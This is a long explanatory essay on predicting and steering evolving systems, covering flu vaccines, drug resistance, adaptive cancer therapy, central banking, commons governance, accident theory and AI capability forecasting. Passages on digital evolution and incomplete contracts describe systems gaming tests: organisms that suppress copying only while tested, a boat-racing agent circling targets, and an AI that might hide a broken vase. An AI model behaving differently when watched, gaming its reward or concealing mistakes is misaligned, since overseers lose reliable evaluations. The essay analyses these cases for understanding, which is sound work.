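Vaccine makers have to forecast evolution outside the laboratory. The World Health Organization chooses the strains for the northern winter's influenza vaccine in February because manufacturing takes about six months. The virus keeps changing during that time.

In 2014, Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that uses mutations to estimate how fast each branch of the influenza virus will spread. On past seasons of H3N2, the fastest-changing type, it correctly predicted growth for 93% of the large branches that grew and decline for 76% of those that declined. Predicting the fate of a single mutation has proved much harder. Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best guide to whether a mutation would take over was how common it already was. A mutation present in 30% of viruses had about a 30% chance of taking over, even if it had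 been rising quickly.

The forecasts are more accurate over shorter periods. John Huddleston and Trevor Bedford estimated in 2024 that cutting the forecast from twelve months to six would reduce the average error by about a quarter, and cutting it to three months would halve the error. Faster manufacture would therefore help vaccine makers for the same reason that quick measurements help a biologist stabilize an insect population.

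A flu vaccine can be useful even if the forecast of which strains will spread is wrong. In 2025, a new branch of H3N2 called subclade K spread after the WHO had chosen the strains for that season's vaccine. Early estimates from the UK Health Security Agency still put the vaccine's protection against hospital attendance at 70–75% for children and 30–40% for adults. The vaccine only needs to resemble the virus closely enough for the immune system to respond to both.

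In a 2023 review of attempts to steer evolution, Lässig, Ville Mustonen and Armita Nourmohammad make a related distinction between control that acts before a population changes and control that responds afterwards. The first kind, which includes vaccination, works only as well as people can predict the change, while an enzyme breeder can wait for the change and measure it.

### Drugs that stop working

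Bacteria also evolve when people try to kill them. The WHO reported in 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that the WHO monitors. Researchers estimated in 2024 that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and would cause 1.91 million in 2050. *Lessons from oncology* (Huijben, Boampong and colleagues, 2026) quotes an older forecast of up to 10 million deaths a year by 2050, which also counted resistant malaria and HIV. Forecasters are therefore much more confident that deaths will rise than about how many there will be.

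Antibiotics still cure most patients who need them, so doctors can generally still control individual infections. But each drug is becoming less useful over time. Huijben and colleagues point out that curing a patient can conflict with keeping a drug useful, because the treatment that cures one patient may spread resistance to others.

It is also hard to tell which policies slow resistance. In seven intensive care units in five European countries, it made no difference whether doctors changed antibiotics over time or gave different ones to different patients. A three-year study in Mexico found little benefit from similar schemes against mosquitoes.

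Farmers have had more success with refuges, which are areas they leave untreated. Suppose one in 1,000 copies of an insect gene gives resistance to a poison, but only to insects with two such copies. About one insect in a million then survives on treated plants. If survivors mated only with each other, all their offspring would be resistant, but when a survivor mates with one of the many ordinary insects from a refuge, their offspring usually have one copy and die on treated plants. Huijben and colleagues report long delays in resistance where farmers combined refuges with high doses, and in some places no resistance at all. But farmers and regulators did not choose those places at random, so other differences between those places and the rest may explain part of the effect.

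### Hitting hard

In 1913, the physician Paul Ehrlich advised doctors to hit infections hard and early. Fast treatment leaves fewer microbes alive to mutate. Andrew Read, Troy Day and Silvie Huijben questioned this advice in 2011. They argued that if a patient already has some resistant microbes, aggressive treatment gives those microbes the greatest possible advantage by killing their competitors.

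An example shows how both can be right. Suppose a patient's body can support a billion bacteria, which double daily when they have plenty of room and grow more slowly as they fill it. A thousand of them are resistant to a drug, and the resistance doesn't slow their growth. If the drug kills all the others at once, the resistant ones reach 800 million in about 22 days. If a doctor instead uses just enough of the drug to hold the total at 800 million, only a fifth of the room is free, so the resistant bacteria grow at a fifth of their full speed and take about 98 days to reach that number.

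Now suppose that no bacteria are resistant at first, but one division in 100 million produces a resistant cell. Killing the bacteria immediately cures the patient. Holding them at 800 million allows about 110 million divisions a day, so the first resistant cell is likely to appear within about a day.

*How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* (Hansen, Woods and Read, 2017) shows mathematically that containment can more than double the time until treatment fails, even if resistance is no disadvantage without the drug. *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (Day and Read, 2016) finds that the risk of resistance typically rises with the dose and then falls. If so, the safest dose is either the smallest that keeps the patient well or the largest the patient can tolerate, and a dose in between may be worse than both. But if the drug itself causes mutations,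 an intermediate dose gives the best chance of a cure in the model from *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment* (Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues, 2021).

Experiments on mice support gentler treatment for at least one disease, malaria. In *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013) found that it made the mice more than 150 times less likely to pass on resistant parasites, without making them sicker.

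HIV therapy is the great success of aggressive treatment. Doctors give several drugs together, and most patients who keep taking them suppress the virus for decades. If one virus in 100 million resists any given one of three drugs, and the resistances are independent, only one in 10²⁴ resists all three, and no patient has nearly that many viruses. But if one mutation protects against two of the drugs, these probabilities can't simply be multiplied, just as the failure probabilities of the airliner's three engines couldn't be when one maintenance mistake affected all three.

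### Containing prostate cancer

Some cancer doctors have tried containment in patients, using adaptive therapy. They stop a drug while many drug-sensitive cells are still alive, so that these cells compete with the resistant ones. They restart the drug when the tumour has grown back.

*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) describes 17 men in Florida whose advanced prostate cancer had become resistant to ordinary hormone treatment. Their doctors measured PSA, a protein in the blood that rises with the amount of cancer. They stopped the drug abiraterone when PSA had fallen by half and resumed it when PSA returned to its original level.

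A simplified version of their model explains why they wanted to keep sensitive cells alive. If there are S sensitive and R resistant cells, room for K cells in all, and each sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones as much as α resistant cells would, the resistant population shrinks when

R + αS > K

Before the trial, Zhang and colleagues assumed that α was about 2, so sensitive cells would have to fill nearly half the available room to make a small population of resistant cells shrink. Data from the trial suggested that α was about 6, in which case a sixth of the room would be enough.

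The men on adaptive therapy went a median of 33.5 months before their cancer progressed, compared with 14.3 months for 16 men who took the drug continuously. Median survival was 58.5 months in the adaptive group and 31.3 months in the continuous group. The adaptive group was off the drug for 46% of the time on average, and four of the men were still cycling on and off it without progression after more than four years.

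The differences are striking, but the trial was not randomised. The researchers found the comparison group by searching the hospital's records for eligible men who had chosen standard treatment. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised an earlier report on the first 11 patients because the groups might have had different prognoses from the start. The 2022 report shows that the groups were similar in age, PSA and tumour grade, but it does not compare three blood measurements that Mistry had named as important.

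The trial's definition of progression may also have favoured adaptive therapy. If a man's scans worsened during a break, he restarted the drug and could stay in the trial. Progression counted only if it happened while he was taking the drug. This definition would not explain the longer survival, but differences between the groups might.

Larger trials of treatment breaks have been less encouraging. *The Optimal Management of Patients with Prostate Cancer with Oligometastatic Disease* covers a randomised trial in men whose cancer still responded to hormone treatment. Gonzalez-Cao, Mayo de las Casas and colleagues (2021), in *Intermittent BRAF inhibition in advanced BRAF mutated melanoma*, tested breaks in patients with a skin cancer, and discuss an earlier trial led by Alain Algazi:

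| Trial | Patients | What determined the breaks | Median with breaks | Median with continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive therapy, prostate | 33, not randomised | PSA | 33.5 months to progression | 14.3 months |
| Intermittent therapy, prostate | 1,535, randomised | PSA, after months of continuous treatment | 5.1 years of survival | 5.8 years |
| Gonzalez-Cao and colleagues, melanoma | 70, randomised | The calendar | 6.9 months to progression | 16.2 months |
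| Algazi's trial, melanoma | 206, randomised | The calendar | 5.5 months to progression | 9.0 months |

The difference in the large prostate trial was inconclusive, and so was the one in Gonzalez-Cao's trial by the usual standard (p = 0.079). *Addressing Drug Resistance in Cancer* explains that the difference in Algazi's trial (p = 0.064) counted as significant only because the researchers had set the threshold at 0.2. Still, none of the three trials showed any sign that treatment breaks helped, although mice with melanoma had done much better with them.

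The melanoma schedules did not directly test adaptive therapy, because they were open-loop control and nobody measured the tumour to decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues blame the result of the large prostate trial on its first eight months of continuous treatment, which they think killed too many sensitive cells. They also think their own patients whose cancer progressed stayed on the drug too long. Both explanations come from simulations with the same model, so they need to be tested on new patients.

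Even with feedback, the doctors may be measuring too little. *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026) explains that the method needs sensitive cells to compete with resistant ones, and ideally to outgrow them without the drug. PSA shows roughly how much cancer there is, but not what share is resistant. Tumour DNA in the blood might show both, and melanoma trials are testing it as a guide to treatment.

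A randomised trial of adaptive therapy in prostate cancer is under way, with a planned total of 168 patients (WhichTrial, *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone*). The Australian sponsor's page, ANZUP's *ANZadapt*, lists the trial as in follow-up and gives no results. Until results are available, the Florida trial is a good reason to test adaptive therapy, but not to adopt it.

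### What the test rewards

Evolution in a computer can go wrong even when the experimenter controls everything. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects cases in which simulated organisms did well on a test in ways its designer had not intended. In one, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would evolve to walk. Some instead evolved tall, rigid bodies and moved quickly by falling over.

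Charles Ofria wanted to prevent his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself too quickly. The test environment had different inputs from the main one, and the organisms evolved to respond to this difference by not copying themselves at all during the test and copying quickly outside it. When Ofria made the inputs alike, the organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test by luck.

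Random variation produced some organisms that passed the test without understanding it, and Ofria's own procedure removed the rest. His second attempt also illustrates Steinhardt's warning about improving a weak check in small steps. Lehman and colleagues gathered these cases because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often such things happen.

### Contraception

People may be the most familiar example of selection producing something other than what it favoured. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more surviving descendants, yet many of their descendants use contraception. Women now have about 2.2 children on average worldwide, compared with about five in the 1960s. Yudkowsky and others warn that if selection for reproduction produced people who want other things, training an AI to score well may produce one that pursues something other than the score.

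The biology behind the argument is sound. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and cared for their children tended to leave descendants, whether or not they wanted descendants. Reliable contraception allowed people to have sex without having children, but the desire for sex remained. Other animals' evolved behaviour can also fail in new surroundings. In the 1980s, biologists in Australia found male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, which had the colour and bumpy texture of a female.

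This was less clearly a failure of control. Nobody set a target for human evolution, and humans have reproduced successfully, with more than eight billion now alive. The AI researcher Quintin Pope also objected in 2023 that selection acts on genes, which only indirectly influence what a person comes to want, while training changes an AI's behaviour directly. This difference weakens the analogy, though a direct method can still reward the wrong thing, as Sims's did.

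The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, less than three human generations ago, while Lenski's bacteria go through three generations in less than a day. Selection has had almost no time to act on how people respond to the pill, and it may yet favour those who want large families. The argument is therefore a strong warning against trusting a system in new conditions because it did well in old ones. It applies less to a developer who keeps testing as conditions change, as Chen and Arnold did by testing their enzyme in the solvent where they wanted it to work. But repeated tests would not have been enough for Ofria, whose organisms behaved differently when he was testing them.

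## Evidence from institutions

Ofria's organisms got past his test by luck, but people can also read a rule, look for a way around it, and sometimes take over the office that enforces it. An institution is a lasting set of rules and the people who apply them. Central banks, courts, village councils and airlines limit some kinds of behaviour without predicting what any particular person will do.

### Steering inflation

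A central bank that targets inflation announces a figure, usually about 2% a year, and changes interest rates to keep inflation close to it. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so people spend less and companies find it harder to raise prices. The bank doesn't need to know which companies will be affected. New Zealand adopted the first such target in 1990, after several other countries had tried to control the money supply instead and found that its relationship with inflation broke down once they targeted it, an example of Goodhart's law.

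The best-known rule for choosing the interest rate comes from the Stanford economist John Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*. In its usual form it is

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5x

Here i is the federal funds rate, the interest rate that American banks charge each other for overnight loans and that the Federal Reserve (the Fed) steers. π is inflation over the past year, and x is the output gap, the percentage by which production exceeds what the economy can sustain. This version assumes that the inflation target and the normal real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) are both 2%, as does the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Current Stance of Monetary Policy Using a Taylor Rule*.

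If inflation is on target and output is at potential, the rule gives a rate of 4%. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% above potential, it gives 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5%.

The rate has to rise by more than inflation because borrowers care about the real rate, which is the rate minus inflation. Suppose the output gap stays at zero, and each point of real rate above 2% lowers the next year's inflation by half a point, while each point below 2% raises it by half a point. With inflation at 6%, Taylor's rule gives a rate of 10% and a real rate of 4%, so inflation falls to 5%, then to 4.25%. Now suppose the bank raises its rate by only half a point for each extra point of inflation. At 6% inflation its rate is 6%, so the real rate is zero and borrowing is cheaper than normal. Inflation rises to 7%, then to 8.25%, although the bank raises its rate every year.

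*The Taylor Rule* reports that the formula matched the Fed's actual interest rate reasonably well from 1987 to 1992. Taylor later compared it with the 1970s, when American inflation was out of control, and found that the Fed had kept rates lower than his rule would have. The economist Athanasios Orphanides objected that officials in the 1970s did not have the figures Taylor used. They greatly overestimated how much the economy could produce. If inflation is 6% and officials think production is 6% below normal when it is actually normal, the rule gives an interest rate of 7% instead of 10%. The real rate, after subtracting inflation, is then only 1%, and inflation rises even though officials followed the rule.

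*Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) avoids this problem by using the data officials had at the time. In nine countries, policy closer to a rule was associated with a more stable economy, mainly because inflation was steadier. The timing of the changes suggests that the policy contributed to the stability, but this is hard to establish because a central bank can also follow a rule more easily when nothing unusual is happening.

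Whether announcing an inflation target makes a difference is less clear. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had also started higher there. After adjusting for this, Ball and Sheridan found no benefit from targeting.

Inflation targeting then failed. In December 2020, the typical Fed official expected prices to rise by 1.8% in 2021, but they rose by more than 5%. In 2022, consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States, 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain. The Fed kept its rate near zero until March of that year. By then, inflation on the measure it targets was nearly 7%, and Taylor's rule gives a rate of about 11% at that level of inflation.

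The Fed therefore departed from the rule, but following it might not have prevented the surge. Brazil's central bank began raising rates in March 2021, a year before the Fed, and inflation there still passed 12%. War and shortages were pushing up prices in many countries. A change in interest rates also usually takes a year or more to have its full effect, so a central bank has to forecast at least that far ahead, just as the biologist with late insect counts had to estimate the present population.

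American inflation fell to about 3% by mid-2023, with the Fed's rate only a little above 5% and unemployment below 4%. Professional forecasters still expected long-run inflation close to 2%, which probably helped, because companies that expect low inflation raise prices less. According to the Lucas critique, expectations can defeat a policy, but here they seem to have supported it. The system recovers well from errors if the target set is "about 2% over a decade or so", but it cannot keep inflation near 2% every year.

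### Getting rid of bad rulers

Someone also has to control the people who set the rules. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that we should organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, since nobody can reliably pick good ones. He thought political philosophers had wrongly concentrated on who should rule. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed. This takes much less foresight than choosing the best ruler, because voters can judge a government by what it has already done.

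Elections are not enough on their own, since a ruler can do a lot of harm before the next one. Wible (2025), in *Hayekian Systems, the Economy, and Complex Phenomena*, also mentions legislatures and judicial review as checks on government officials. South Korea showed how quickly such checks can work. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol unexpectedly declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Within three hours, 190 legislators had entered the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. The parliament impeached Yoon eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April. Nobody had to predict what he would do, but the outcome also depended on the soldiers' reluctance to use force against legislators.

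Peaceful removal of rulers is rarer than people in old democracies may assume. The political scientist Adam Przeworski counted 544 changes of power through elections and 577 through coups between 1788 and 2008.

Where elections are secure, they seem to prevent sudden disasters better than deaths that happen every year, because voters punish a government more readily for the disasters. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines do not happen in working democracies, because a government that allowed one would face a hostile press and lose the next election. China's famine of 1959–61 killed tens of millions of people, and India has had nothing comparable since independence. But Sen and Jean Drèze also estimated that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to add up to more deaths every eight years than the famine caused.

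A ruler can also weaken the checks one at a time. Hugo Chávez won a fair election in Venezuela in 1998. His allies enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 in 2004 and filled the new seats with supporters, and a referendum in 2009 abolished term limits. In 2024, the electoral council declared his successor, Nicolás Maduro, the winner without publishing detailed results, although the opposition's copies of the tally sheets showed that he had lost heavily. By then the same party controlled the council, the court and the army, so the checks were no longer independent and failed together.

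Erosion does not always go that far. Poland's governing party spent eight years bringing courts and public television under its influence, then lost the 2023 election and left office. Experts disagree about whether democracy is declining globally. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg reported in 2025 that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and only 19 more democratic, but its scores rely heavily on experts' judgements. Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of a global decline in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections. Those measures might miss damage that has not yet affected an election, so neither kind of evidence settles the question.

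### Rules that users make

Governments are not always needed to make rules. Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will ruin it. Suppose 20 herders share a pasture. An extra cow is worth €100 to its owner but costs each herder, including the owner, €10 in grass. The owner gains €90, so every herder adds a cow. Each then gains €100 from the cow but loses €200 in grass, and ends up €100 worse off.

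Many experts concluded that only private ownership or the state could prevent the overuse of shared resources. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for long periods, in some cases centuries. She found no single rule that they all used, but in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight design principles describing the kinds of rules that last.

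Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, assessed 91 later studies and scored their support for the principles from 1 to 5. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". They also looked at 77 cases, splitting some principles into two, and compared successes with failures wherever a case had enough information:

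| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Someone watches the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
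| Penalties increase with the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Small groups belong to larger organisations | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The remaining principles are that the resource itself should have clear boundaries, rules should suit local conditions, disputes should be cheap to settle, and the government should let users organise. Cox and colleagues found at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones for every principle.

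Monitoring is the feedback in these systems, and its quality depends on who pays for it. Cox and colleagues describe two guarded forests in Nepal. In one, each household contributed to the guards' pay and users supervised them. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users had no say over them, and people began to cut too much wood. Monitoring can also take almost no money or effort. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water neighbouring fields in turn, so those waiting for water can see anyone who takes it out of turn.

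Outsiders often lack the knowledge to write such rules. A Nepalese municipality banned people from taking anything from a forest, including the fallen leaves and twigs that villagers had always collected for animal bedding and firewood. Few people obeyed, and the forest deteriorated. This supports Hayek's point about local knowledge, although the villagers had relied on their own deliberately agreed rules rather than on prices.

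The figures in the table probably exaggerate how much the principles achieve. The people who described each case usually knew whether it had succeeded, which may have affected what they noticed. Cause and effect can also run the other way. In a study of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. Critics add that some boundaries need to be vague. For instance, herders in the Sahel negotiate access to overlapping pastures as conditions change.

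Newcomers can also upset an arrangement that has long worked. At Chilika Lake in India, outsiders began competing with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and four people were shot in 1999 as a result of the conflict. Ostrom's principles work best among people who can see what the others are doing and expect to need their cooperation in the future.

### Accidents and the organisations that avoid them

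After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to have serious accidents, however well people run them. He identified two dangerous features. The first is complex interactions, in which small faults combine in ways that operators do not expect and may not understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, in which one event leads to the next too fast for operators to work out what is happening. Perrow called accidents in systems with both features "normal", meaning inevitable rather than frequent.

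He also warned that safety devices make a system more complex. The designers of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added a metal plate as a safety measure. In 1966, the plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, melting part of the fuel.

Researchers at Berkeley drew a more hopeful conclusion from organisations that could have failed disastrously many times but had not. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described examples in 1991, including air traffic control centres and American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, officers give orders by rank in quiet periods, but when aircraft are landing every minute, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, and even a junior sailor can call off a landing. The crews also train constantly and look for small errors before they combine. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarises a later paper by Karl Weick and colleagues,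 who attributed this success to "collective mindfulness", a habit of attention that people must continually renew.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both theories, which are also hard to refute. If a dangerous plant runs for 30 years without an accident, a follower of Perrow can say the accident is still to come. If a "high-reliability organisation" has an accident, its admirers can say it was not highly reliable after all.

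Aviation is a better test because there are so many flights. An airliner is complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow's theory implies that accidents will never stop, and they haven't. The International Air Transport Association (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. But the death rate has fallen sharply. *MIT* (newmobility.news, 2024) reports that one in 350,000 passengers died in 1968–1977, compared with one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. According to MIT News, flying has become about twice as safe every decade. If complexity sets a minimum level of risk, airlines have not reached it yet.

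A single year's figures are weak evidence about this trend. The 394 deaths on board in 2025 were about twice the five-year average, but two crashes caused more than three-quarters of them. If fatal accidents happen independently at an average of six a year, about a quarter of years will have eight or more by chance. IATA's five-year figures are more informative, with one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

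The way an airline is run also seems to matter, which supports the Berkeley researchers' view. In 2025, airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The comparison is imperfect because airlines choose to be audited, and the others may use worse airports or more propeller aircraft, which have more accidents. African airlines had a rate of 7.86 and North Asian airlines 0.16, though the North Asian figure comes from a single accident.

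IATA found that countries had properly completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and only 19% in Africa. Investigators use these reports to publish the causes of a crash so that every airline can correct them, and this learning is supposed to explain much of the improvement. Russia and its neighbours had the highest completion rate, 81%, but still had the second-highest accident rate in 2025.

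Sometimes the information exists and nobody acts on it. Atlas Magazine's *IATA* (2026) recounts how an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan Airport on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other near the airport. On 85 of those occasions, the aircraft had been within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically. The danger was already in the data, so this was not the kind of hidden interaction that Perrow described. But the the collision counts against the idea that good organisations can be relied on to stay attentive, because air traffic control was one of La Porte and Consolini's examples.

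A system's designers partly decide how tightly it is coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep airliners miles apart, which gives them time to correct an error. The helicopter route near Reagan Airport left almost no such margin.

Even when a crash kills hundreds of people, the rest of the aviation industry can learn from it, an advantage that many dangerous technologies lack. The falling accident rate is therefore good evidence that people can make a complex system much safer by trial and error, but we can't infer much from it about systems whose first serious accident could leave no one able to learn from it.

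### What a contract leaves out

Airlines write detailed procedures, but most employers cannot list everything an employee should and should not do. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly clear promise does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

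Some gaps in contracts are oversights, but the parties leave others on purpose because a clause would cost too much to write or a court could not check whether someone had kept to it. They may also expect to know more later and prefer to decide then.

Adding a clause for everything that can be measured may make matters worse. Mechanics who are paid for each repair have a reason to recommend unnecessary ones. A fixed wage weakens that incentive, though it also gives them less reason to work fast. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when part of a job is hard to measure, the best contract may reward the measurable part only weakly. Their example was teachers, who might neglect teaching creative thinking if their pay depended on test scores.

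Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers have the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, but the designer cannot think of every situation. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for scoring points. The program learned to circle a group of targets that gave points and never finished the race.

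Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. After the robot is trained, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function doesn't account for vases. A person whose contract also left out vases would walk around it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that a court would probably side with the employer, and that other people would think badly of her. She may also feel ashamed. Courts and social norms fill the gap in her contract, and both sides knew they would when they signed it.

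A rule against breaking vases would not be enough for the robot, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients need urgently, hardly anyone will care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI that can work out what the community would consider wrong and that counts this disapproval against an action, rather than AI that designers program with a fixed list of values.

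This is a sensible answer to the problem of unforeseen situations, but it is easier to get an AI to predict disapproval than to get it to act on that prediction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that fines and exclusion seem difficult to apply to an AI, so the penalty would have to be built into its design. Designers would then have to specify that penalty correctly too. If they penalised only the disapproval that the AI expects people to express, it might do better by breaking the vase and hiding the pieces than by walking around it.

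Human employees also hide mistakes, and institutions cope because most of the losses are small and someone can put them right afterwards. For example, a court can order an employee to pay for a broken vase. Because no court can undo a disaster, the law relies much less on filling gaps in the rules afterwards for the worst outcomes. People need a licence before they can handle explosives, even if they understand what others would find unacceptable.

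## How predictable and reliable AI systems are now

Developers can forecast some properties of their AI systems very accurately, but these are mostly not the properties that customers or licensing authorities care about. A government that wanted to license AI systems, for example, would need to know how often they fail and in what way.

### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next word or part of a word in a text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. The loss falls smoothly as models grow. If N is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, then roughly

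loss ∝ N^(−α)

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI estimated that a language model with ten times as many parameters has a loss, a measure of its prediction error, about 16% lower. Developers call this kind of relationship a scaling law. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

But people use models for their abilities, and particular abilities can appear abruptly. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic contrasted the smooth loss curves with examples such as three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

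In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If its success rate per step rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. Measuring the success rate per step would have made the jump less surprising. But developers can take such measurements only for abilities they have thought of testing.

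### How capability forecasts have done

In 2021, Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of what AI would score on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. The forecasters' central estimate was 13%, but the best model scored 50%.

A popular basis for forecasts is now the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown from about one hour in February 2025 to four hours in April 2026. METR estimated a horizon of about 17 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from that month.

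Some of this growth came from a change in how it was measured. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimates fell for older models and rose for some recent ones, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. But even 165 days is well under seven months, so progress on such tasks had sped up by either estimate.

Insiders have underestimated progress too. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in late 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast at Anthropic as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

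Forecasts of AI's progress on ordinary work may have been too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares such forecasts with data from inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completed there 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but they come from work that people actually wanted done.

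One likely reason for the difference is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around 2024, when such training became common, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's newest measurements fit this explanation. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave models longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

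### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Even with an accurate forecast of a model's average ability, a customer would not know whether to trust it with a particular task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes forecasting whether an output will be valid, meaning good enough and safe enough for its purpose, without predicting the output itself. A company that orders a marketing speech may want surprising wording, but it also wants to know beforehand that the speech will follow the outline and offend nobody.

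The forecaster can be a separate program, much simpler than the AI. It learns from records of which tasks the AI did well and makes its prediction before the AI starts a task.

Suppose an insurer receives 100 requests for letters, and its AI would write 80 of them acceptably. A predictor classifies 60 requests as routine and 40 as unusual. The AI would write 59 of the routine letters acceptably, but only 21 of the unusual ones. If the insurer gives the AI only the routine requests, the success rate rises from 80% to 98% without any change to the AI. People then write the other 40 letters, including 21 that the AI could have handled.

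This is more modest than proving that a system always works, but more useful than knowing its average performance. The predictor does not have to predict the wording of the letters, so it needs far less foresight than the kind Yampolskiy's proof rules out. But it relies on new requests resembling old ones. If the insurer starts selling a different kind of policy, the records may no longer show which letters are routine.

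### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons come from a simple predictor of this kind, with one input. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time t that a human expert needs for the task:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 shows that the 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons for six recent models, all on the same set of tasks, from the data that METR had published by October 2026:

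| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
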